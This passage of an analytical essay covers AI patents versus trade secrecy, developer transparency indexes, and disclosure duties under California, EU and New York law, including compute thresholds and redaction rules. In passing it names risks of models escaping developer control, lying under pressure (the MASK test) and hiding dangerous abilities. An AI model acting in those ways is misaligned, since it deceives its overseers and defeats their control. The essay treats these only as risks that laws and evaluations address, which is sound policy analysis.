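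One commenter doubted that the European Patent Office would accept such a claim, because the scope of "user instructions" was unclear and one example might not support so broad a method. That sounds plausible, since the European boards refused to let applicants leave such gaps for the reader to fill in the decisions on blood pressure and furnace wear. The commenter also expected few AI patents in general, because applicants would not want to disclose their training data.

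OpenAI obtained some of these patents within nine or ten months of filing. The IPKat interprets the speed as a sign that OpenAI wanted to be able to enforce its patents or bargain with them. A patent becomes public when it is granted, so OpenAI gave up several months of confidentiality for faster protection. It lost little, because anyone using ChatGPT could already see most of what these patents describe.

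### Patent or secret?

A company has little reason to keep a feature secret if customers can figure out how it works by using the product. Training methods are easier to keep secret, because a competitor can query a model thousands of times, and even train another model on its answers, without learning what mixture of data the developer used or how it kept the training run stable.

Patents on training methods are also hard to enforce, because a rival laboratory uses the method inside its own data centre, where the patent holder cannot see it. The owner of a patent on a text-editing feature, by contrast, can look for the feature in rival products. A court can order a defendant to hand over internal records, but the patent holder first needs some grounds for suing.

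Many methods also don't stay useful for long. A patent can take several years to obtain, as the IPKat notes, and by then the developer may have replaced the method. Twenty years of protection is worth much more to a drug company than to a developer that changes its training methods with each model.

Developers also cannot be sure that US law will protect their inventions. US courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, and much of machine learning is mathematics. IPWatchdog notes that AI inventions remain open to challenge on this ground. An applicant can withdraw before publication if an examiner objects early, but a court may invalidate the patent years later, after competitors have had time to read it.

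Secrecy has its own risks, most obviously that employees leave. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers think competition for engineers and the lack of other legal protection are pushing AI companies towards trade-secret lawsuits. Such cases can be hard to win. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached employees and encouraged them to take secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had pointed instead to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time. It amended its complaint, but Lin dismissed the case for good in June because xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according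 to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

A larger dispute involves hardware. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 and later alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of learning about an unreleased device from an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI says 400 people have moved to it from Apple.

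Patents ought to be more attractive when employees often move between companies, since a patent binds a new employer however it learned of the invention. But the owner of a patent on a training method may never find out that the new employer is using the method.

A rival can also discover the same technique independently and patent it. *Trade Secrets As Supplement To Patent Protection*, a short article by patent specialists, explains that a secret invention does not count as earlier technology that would block the rival's patent. In most countries the original inventor may keep using the technique if it can prove that it was doing so, or had prepared to, before the rival applied.

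Companies can combine patents and trade secrecy by patenting an algorithm and keeping the training data secret. Readers of the patent may then find it too expensive to assemble data that would reproduce the result. This also makes the patent harder to license, because a customer who pays to use the algorithm still can't make it work well without the data.

### A calculation with invented numbers

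Suppose a laboratory discovers a training technique that is worth $v$ dollars for each month in which no rival uses it, and that stays useful for $L$ months. Rivals would take $t_s$ months to work out the secret. If the laboratory applies for a patent, they can read about the technique after $t_p$ months. From then on the patent helps only if it survives a legal challenge, with probability $q$, and the laboratory can detect copying, with probability $d$. Ignoring legal costs, licence fees and any wait between publication and grant, the expected values are

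$$\text{Secrecy} = v\,t_s \qquad\qquad \text{Patent} = v\,\big[t_p + q\,d\,(L - t_p)\big]$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $v$ is \$10 million, $L$ is 36 months, $t_s$ is 30 months, $t_p$ is 18 months, $q = 0.6$ and $d = 0.2$. Secrecy is then worth 30 × \$10 million = \$300 million, and the patent is worth \$10 million × (18 + 0.12 × 18), or about \$202 million. Even if the laboratory could detect every copy, the patent would be worth only \$288 million. If departing engineers shortened the life of the secret to 20 months, secrecy would be worth \$200 million, nearly the same as the patent's original \$202 million.

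Another example is a visible product feature with the same monthly value and useful life, which rivals copy two months after launch. The company applies for a patent at launch, gets it after ten months and detects 90% of copying. The patent is worth \$20 million for the first two months plus 0.6 × 0.9 × 26 × \$10 million for the last 26, or about \$160 million.

A law might instead make the developer publish full details of both inventions at month 6, with no exclusive right in return:

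| | Training technique | Visible feature |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | \$300 million | \$20 million |
| Patent | \$202 million | \$160 million |
| Compelled publication, no exclusivity | \$60 million | \$20 million |

Compared with secrecy, the law costs the developer nothing on a feature that rivals have already copied, but it removes four-fifths of the value of the secret technique. If the technique cost \$100 million to discover, a developer that expected to publish it at month 6 would lose \$40 million and might not fund the research. It would have made \$200 million by keeping the technique secret, or about \$102 million by patenting it.

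### Would compelled publication weaken incentives?

The usual objection to compelled publication follows from these figures. Developers pay for research partly to get ahead of competitors, so they have less reason to pay for it if a law lets competitors catch up at once. Harshaw spent 17 years learning to grow its large crystal. If a law had made it publish the process in 1966, any competitor could have legally done what Bicron did.

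Some of the developer's loss would be a gain to others, since rivals could use the technique and customers might get better or cheaper models. *Trade Secrets As Supplement To Patent Protection* argues that secrecy makes companies spend heavily on problems that others have already solved. It acknowledges that companies working separately develop a wider range of technologies, but says this seldom outweighs the waste. The argument is a good reason to value shared knowledge, but it doesn't explain who would pay for the next discovery.

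Another reply is that developers have other ways to recover their investment. Competing takes computing power, skilled staff and customers, which a rival cannot get by reading a document. A technique may also pay for itself through internal use. If the technique in the example saved \$3 million a month in computing for all 36 months, regardless of who else knew about it, the developer would gain another \$108 million and the research would be profitable even with compelled publication. That assumes competition does not force the developer to pass the savings on to customers.

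Developers that publish their weights give away the finished model and continue to invest, which seems to support this reply, but they tend to keep secret how they made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Ai2 does publish how it makes its models, but as a non-profit it doesn't have to earn back its costs from sales.

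Hegde and colleagues found that research spending rose after the US publication law, but the companies they studied could still get patents, so the finding doesn't show what would happen without exclusive rights. The transformer is also an unclear precedent. Publishing it helped the whole field, including OpenAI, which built ChatGPT on Google's architecture. Google had a patent application pending, but a company looking back on this might still decide to publish less.

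The amount of detail a law requires probably matters most. Suppose it requires only a summary of the technique, and rivals work it out at month 24 instead of month 30. The secret is still worth \$240 million, and the \$100 million research project still makes a large profit. The objection is therefore serious for a complete training recipe, but much weaker for the total amount of computing used or for safety-test results that don't help anyone build a model.

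### What developers publish unasked

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what companies disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

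The average score on the index was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-model company Midjourney scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though both publish their models' weights.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so it seems to have fallen sharply. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, as Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions and left only nine unchanged. Companies also participated less, and much of the improvement in 2024 had come from new information in reports they wrote for the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its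 training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, such as its size and the mixture of languages and subjects. On average, they earned 15% of the available points in this category, compared with 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing and 69% for acceptable-use policies. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from the model having trained on the answers.

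The averages hide a difference between developers, shown here as the percentage of points each earned:

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Computing | 0 | 0 | 11 | 44 | 100 |
| Basic facts about the model | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Safety measures in the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 80 |

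OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a fair amount about risks and safety measures but almost nothing about how they built their models. DeepSeek did the reverse. Google files hundreds of patent applications a year, but it earned no points for disclosing basic facts about Gemini 2.5, including its size and architecture. In 2017, by contrast, Google researchers published the transformer's number of layers and optimizer settings. Filing many patents evidently doesn't lead a company to describe its main model.

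These scores measure only whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure was true. Outsiders could do little to check even what companies disclosed about risks. Four of the 13 companies published risk evaluation results when they released their models, and only IBM provided enough code and prompts for others to repeat its evaluation.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies stay silent because copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, computing may be a competitive advantage, and they could face legal claims if they report risks. They also argue that IBM's score shows secrecy is largely a choice, since nothing prevented IBM from answering almost every question.

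IBM had less to lose, however. It put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at about $10 million, and it sells mainly to businesses. The index's four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. That gives some support to Tomei and colleagues' idea that customers can reward openness, at least when the customers are companies. It is weaker evidence that the same rewards would persuade a developer to disclose how it built a far more expensive model.

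Some developers share more in private than they publish. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines 13 organisations and finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead developers to share information privately, while public reporting on the effects of models remains uneven.

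## What publication laws make developers reveal

Since January 2026, two California laws have required frontier developers to disclose some of what they know about their training data and safety precautions. The European Union has similar rules, and New York's are due to take effect in January 2027. The first documents developers have published under these laws give some indication of whether premise 4 holds, that is, whether developers disclose what safety oversight needs.

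### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

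A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits these risks. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The law lets the developer choose its own tests and thresholds.

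Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Smaller companies need only include contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, though the office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents from January 2027. Theft of a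 frontier model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft until someone was hurt.

California's other law, AB 2013, covers training data. It applies to generative AI of any size released to Californians since January 2022, and the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111* requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, say how the data serves the system's purpose, and give the number and types of data points. They must say whether they bought or licensed the data and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information. They must also say how they cleaned the data, when they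 collected it and first used it, and whether they used synthetic (AI-generated) data.

*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a policy group that supports the law, notes that developers do not have to publish weights, source code or every detail of the architecture. The law contains no penalties of its own. In *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Popular AI (2026) expects the state to enforce the law through its general law against unfair competition. The disclosure requirement was still in force at the end of November 2026, while an appeals court considered xAI's request to block it.

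### The European Union and New York

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosures to officials and others to the public. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, or to a national authority. It covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the data, and the computing and energy used. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also document its evaluations and adversarial tests. Officials must keep all this confidential. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents.

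The public gets much less. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes two copyright duties under Article 53. Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners' opt-outs from data mining. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Kochetkov notes that copyright owners cannot inspect the training data, so this summary is their only routine source of information.

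A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The delay the Commission proposed in November 2025 was mainly for the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

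New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow SB 53 more closely. From 1 January 2027, it will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

Federal law could still override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

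The table shows who receives information about each part of a frontier model under the four laws. "Regulator" includes documents that a developer hands over only when officials ask.

| Part of the model | SB 53 | AB 2013 | EU AI Act | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nobody | Nobody | Regulator | Nobody |
| Weights | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless the Commission demands access to evaluate the model | Nobody |
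| Training data | Nobody | Public, in summary | Public, in summary; more detail to regulator | Nobody |
| Training recipe | Nobody | Public, but only on data cleaning and synthetic data | Regulator | Nobody |
| Training compute | Nobody | Nobody | Regulator | Nobody |
| Safety tests | Public, in summary | Nobody | Regulator; sometimes a public summary | Public, in summary |
| Serious incidents | Regulator | Nobody | Regulator | Regulator |

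Rivals would learn very little about how to build a model from what these laws make developers publish. Even in Europe, the details closest to a patent specification go to officials, who do not compete with developers. Patent law treats the person who checks a disclosure and the person who builds from it as one reader, but legislators have in effect separated them here. The objection that compulsory publication destroys the incentive to do research is therefore weak against the current laws. Whether the public learns enough about safety depends on how developers fill in the documents they publish.

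### What developers say about their data

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. According to the summary, OpenAI uses public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Together these contain "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video. Some may be copyrighted, and some may include personal information. OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018 and first used it to develop systems in 2021.

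The summary discloses that OpenAI trains on its users' conversations unless they opt out, and that it uses synthetic data. But it doesn't name any datasets, websites or partners, and it doesn't distinguish between models. On data cleaning, OpenAI writes that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy, which almost any developer of a large language model could also write.

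xAI (2025) put its Californian summary at the end of its safety framework. It describes the data in equally broad terms, as public internet data, material from third parties, data from users and contractors, and data generated internally. It gives a little more detail about training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, from answers that a program can verify and from grades given by other models. It also lists when each model began training. Four models, from Grok 3 to Grok 4 Fast, all have the same starting date of about September 2024, so they may have grown out of the same original training run. An outsider could not have learned that from using the models.

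Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. AB 2013 could in principle give her a source and a collection period to check, but xAI says that it has collected public internet data at various times since March 2023, so she can rule out almost nothing.

Goodwin found that Anthropic's filing follows the law's list of topics more closely than OpenAI's and mentions a web crawler, but neither filing identifies any datasets. No official has said how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. Goodwin expects other developers to use these first filings as a guide, so the least informative reading of the law could become the norm.

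The European template leaves less room for this because it divides the subject into separate questions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) runs to seven pages about one model. OpenAI collected data for the model as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before putting it on the European market. The summary names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot. It also says that OpenAI generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other models it does not name. A safety researcher might use this information to check GPT-6 Astra for faults already known in the three named models.

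The sizes are less useful. OpenAI ticked the top band for every kind of data. For text, that band covers anything over 10 trillion tokens, so the true figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. OpenAI dates the crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026, but it was founded only in December 2015, so someone else's crawler presumably collected some of the material. Asked whether it had licensing agreements with copyright owners, OpenAI chose "other" instead of "yes" or "no", and wrote that it has broad partnerships that may include access to material that is not public.

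The most obvious omission is the list of websites. The template has a box for the most relevant domain names crawled, and the version the Commission issued in July 2025 asks large developers for the top 10% by the amount of content taken. OpenAI listed kinds of site, such as academic repositories, government resources and document-sharing services, but gave no domain names.

Neither did xAI, whose *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists nearly the same kinds of site in nearly the same order. Both companies also describe their data as having "strong English coverage and substantial representation across EU official languages". A reader could not use these descriptions to tell the two models apart. xAI's summary does differ in saying that the company has licensed text and images, that it trained Grok 4.5 on people's conversations with the model, and that it has not signed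 the Code of Practice's commitments on copyright.

Under the enablement rule, patent examiners judge a description by what a reader could do with it. Nobody examines a training-data summary before a developer publishes it, and officials cannot tell from the term "high-level" what a reader should be able to do with the summary. A legislature could adopt a similar test without requiring developers to disclose their training recipes. For example, it might require that the owner of a large website be able to tell from the summary whether the developer had crawled the site.

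### A safety framework with and without numbers

Safety frameworks are more relevant to premise 4. xAI's December 2025 framework, written to comply with SB 53, named the tests xAI used to measure dangerous knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory work with viruses. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and BioLP-bench requires a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking challenges.

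xAI also set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a private test of biology and chemistry. On MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, it had to be dishonest less than half the time.

Outsiders can test or dispute numbers like these. MASK is a published test, so a researcher could run it on Grok and compare the result with xAI's limit. The researcher could also object that a model that lies 45% of the time under pressure would pass. The private biology test is harder to judge because outsiders can't see how difficult the questions are, but at least xAI committed to a result.

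The framework that xAI (2026) published in June 2026 no longer includes the numbers. It says the company uses "a set of benchmarks" but does not name them. xAI will release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable after reviewing "risk tiers", which the framework does not define. In other respects, the new version is more informative. It adds large-scale manipulation to the list of risks and names the security standard xAI follows. xAI also treats hacking as a more serious risk than before. In December, it said outside tests had found its models less capable than a human professional, and it relied on the models to refuse harmful requests. In June, it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it also described filters and monitoring.

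SB 53 gives developers a reason to prefer the vaguer version, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If xAI had released a model that answered 1 in 10 of the restricted questions, a breach of the December framework would have been easy to prove. Under the vaguer version, the state's attorney general would have to prove that xAI had released a model without determining that its risks were acceptable, which would be very hard. Patent applicants write loosely for a similar reason.

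xAI may have had other reasons for the change. It rewrote much of the document to follow the European Code of Practice, for example. Under SB 53, a developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't say how precise either version has to be. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A vague statement is hard to prove false.

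### What developers may redact

SB 53 also lets a developer redact what it publishes when this is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. In the published document, the developer must describe what kind of information is missing and justify its removal, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

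Suppose a laboratory finds a cheap way to tell whether a model is hiding its ability to help make a weapon. In its report, the laboratory could replace the explanation of the method with a note that it has removed a testing method rivals could copy. Readers would know that the method exists but could not judge whether it works.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, objects that nobody has to check these claims. Two weeks before California's SB 53 became law, he wrote about it and similar bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan. Only California's bill gave the attorney general no power to request the unredacted document, and the final law does not mention such a power either. The attorney general can sue a developer whose published document does not comply, and would presumably see the full text during the case. But the attorney general would first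 need a reason to suspect that a redaction was unjustified, and the evidence would be in the redacted passage.

Hattingh's first concern is lawful redactions. A company's way of testing a model can be a trade secret, and so can the fact that it is pursuing a particular capability. If a rival could copy a new testing procedure from the basic idea alone, the developer might be entitled to withhold the whole procedure, however much the public needed to know.

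Hattingh also expects companies to claim too much information as trade secrets. Often no one can be sure whether information is a trade secret until a court decides, so a developer with a doubtful claim has good reason to make it. Auditors, which the Illinois and Michigan bills would have required, might catch the worst cases, but he doubts that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle the unclear ones.

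He proposes two changes. One is a public-interest exception, which would stop a developer from using trade secrecy to withhold information that was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still withhold the information if publishing it would endanger public safety or national security, and the law could list items, such as model weights, that always stay secret.

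The other is a procedure for challenging redactions:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The attorney general compares them with the legal standard.
3. If the attorney general objects, the developer can reply and suggest another way of giving the public the information.
4. The developer publishes the revised document.

Companies already face such challenges when they claim a hazardous chemical's identity as a trade secret, and several states have similar rules for fracking. Hattingh considers the public-interest exception more important, partly because he fears that unqualified protection now would help developers defeat stricter laws in court later.

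There is a reasonable case for leaving the clause alone. The developer chooses what to write in its framework, so it may write less if it expects to lose control over sensitive passages. Redaction at least leaves a visible gap with an explanation. The word "necessary" already sets a limit, and the law protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks who report violations to the attorney general. Hattingh's exception is also hard to apply in advance. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the public needs to know how a test works or only how the model scored, and a developer that guessed wrong could not restore its secret's value.

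That last argument is much stronger against the exception than against the challenge procedure. If only the attorney general sees the redacted text, rivals learn nothing when a redaction turns out to be justified. The state would need staff who could judge the claims, but only a few large developers would be making them.

A developer can also show an outside evaluator evidence that it keeps from the public. Anthropic did this voluntarily for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that, to avoid helping other developers,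 Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

This supports Hattingh's worry that the most informative evidence may also be the most commercially sensitive. It also shows how much an independent reader helps. METR published its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under SB 53, only the developer that made a redaction has to describe it. Legislators could require an outside evaluator to say whether a report's conclusions depend on the redacted passages, which would reveal no secrets.

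None of these reforms would help with information that a developer never wrote down. For example, a company that says only that it uses "a set of benchmarks" has no details to redact.

### Counting to 10²⁶

SB 53 applies to a model only if its training took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and the RAISE Act has the same threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth as many, and the Commission can designate other models as posing systemic risk.

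A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, every one of those weights takes part in about six operations, two when the model makes its prediction and four when training corrects it. An imaginary model that uses 300 billion weights and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs

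$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, which is below the Californian threshold.

Besides the original training run, the statute counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If reinforcement learning takes another $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the total is $9.2 \times 10^{25}$, and the developer can release the model without a transparency report. If an update six months later takes $1 \times 10^{25}$ more, the total reaches $1.02 \times 10^{26}$, and the updated model is a frontier model, although it may be only slightly more capable than the one before.

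The statute is less clear about other computing. It does not mention the operations that older models perform to generate synthetic data, and there could be many of these for a model like GPT-6 Astra. It also counts all integer and floating-point operations equally, whether they use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, though a chip can do 8-bit operations much faster. A developer can therefore change its total by choosing a different number format.

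The threshold can miss models that advance the frontier. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic later clarified that its figure included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). The models were therefore below the threshold even under the statute's broad counting method.

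Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under SB 53. One commenter on that post, Vladimir Nesov, thinks its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than $10^{26}$ operations. A single model above that threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic would then need a safety framework. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a smaller one. The protection for employees is broader and covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer makes.

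The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given level of ability, a model that would have taken $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations takes $7.5 \times 10^{25}$, and the law no longer covers it even though it is just as dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point in remarks reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He said that Anthropic had called $10^{26}$ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had been recommending $10^{25}$ for large developers since June. He expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently.

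A lower threshold would cover more models that pose little danger. This seems tolerable, since companies with less than $500 million in revenue would still be exempt from the most demanding duties. The threshold would also need lowering again as methods improved. McCandlish wants rules to also consider a model's abilities, which are closer to what matters for safety. But a developer can estimate how much computing a model will need before training starts, while it can measure the model's abilities only afterwards.

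California has to consider this trade-off. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the department must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department can only make recommendations. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

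Outsiders cannot easily verify which models the current definition covers. SB 53 does not require developers to publish their training compute, so a reader who finds no transparency report for a new model cannot tell whether the developer broke the law or the model was too small to be covered. Estimating training compute from outside is difficult even for people who follow the subject closely. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. After the company's statement, he thought some of them probably took less than a third of that, and he revised his assumptions about their size, the number format and how efficiently Anthropic ran its chips.

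Developers usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's general statement had a downside. A legislature could limit that downside by requiring developers to publish only the band the total falls in, with one boundary between bands set at the legal threshold. The EU already uses bands for disclosing the amount of training data.

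## Can a state force a developer to publish its trade secrets?

An inventor can turn down the patent bargain, as Harshaw did, but a publication law applies to developers whether or not they agree to it. Premise 3 assumes that a government can force them to publish. In the United States, two constitutional amendments limit that power. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. The First Amendment protects a company's right to stay silent as well as its right to speak.

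xAI invoked both in December 2025, when it sued to block California's training-data law, AB 2013. Its property claim depends largely on how courts read a 1984 decision about pesticides.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit data on how it affects health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million producing such data. It sued because a 1978 law let the agency publish the data and rely on it when a competitor applied to register a similar product.

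In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay if it discloses them. Whether it owed Monsanto anything depended on when the company had submitted the data:

| Date of submission | What the law said at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
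| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency could not disclose data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could publish health and safety data, and rivals could rely on it on fixed terms | No |

In a takings case, courts usually weigh the three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): how much the owner loses, what kind of action the government took, and whether the owner had invested with a reasonable expectation that the law would protect the property. In *Monsanto*, the third factor decided the outcome.

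From 1972 to 1978, Congress explicitly promised confidentiality, and Monsanto relied on that promise. Congress had made no such promise before 1972, and Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a company could not assume its data would stay secret in an industry that had long attracted "great public concern and significant government regulation". After 1978, companies knew the terms before they submitted anything, and he wrote that giving the agency data in exchange for the benefits of registration "can hardly be called a taking".

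The Court did not stop the agency from publishing even the data from the middle period, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. The Fifth Amendment therefore allows the state to force disclosure if it pays for the loss. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the state might owe \$240 million, the value that a secret training technique lost when the developer was forced to publish it.

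Blackmun also limited which losses count. A company may have a claim if rivals can use the disclosed data to improve their own products, but not if customers stop buying its pesticide because the data shows it is harmful. By the same reasoning, a developer that had to publish poor safety results could not demand payment for the customers it lost. It would have a better claim if the report also revealed to rivals a new and valuable way of testing models.

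### Cigarette ingredients

A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the additives in each brand in order of weight. The state could publish the lists if it had scientific grounds to think this could reduce health risks. The companies already reported ingredients to the federal government, but they did not have to list them by brand, and federal officials had to keep the information confidential.

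In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston held that a Massachusetts law allowing the state to publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists was an unconstitutional taking. Tobacco was heavily regulated, but the companies could still reasonably expect to keep their recipes secret. This is the best precedent for a developer that has never received an explicit promise of confidentiality.

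One of the judges, Bruce Selya, would have gone further and treated the law as a "per se" taking. Courts use that label when the government seizes property outright, such as land for a road, and they then decide the case without weighing factors. In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) knows of no company that has won a trade-secret case on this theory. He points out that the theory fits trade secrets poorly, because publishing a secret destroys it instead of transferring it to the government.

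The Massachusetts law required much more precise information than AB 2013 does. An ordered list of the additives in one brand would substantially help a rival copy its flavour. A "high-level summary" of training data might not help a rival nearly as much, depending on how much detail the summary must contain.

### How much protection silence gets

Judges do not treat all compelled speech alike, and the outcome often depends on which of three tests they apply:

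- **Strict scrutiny.** The state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and has tailored it narrowly. Few laws survive.
- ***Central Hudson* (1980).** This intermediate test is for commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest and must not go further than necessary.
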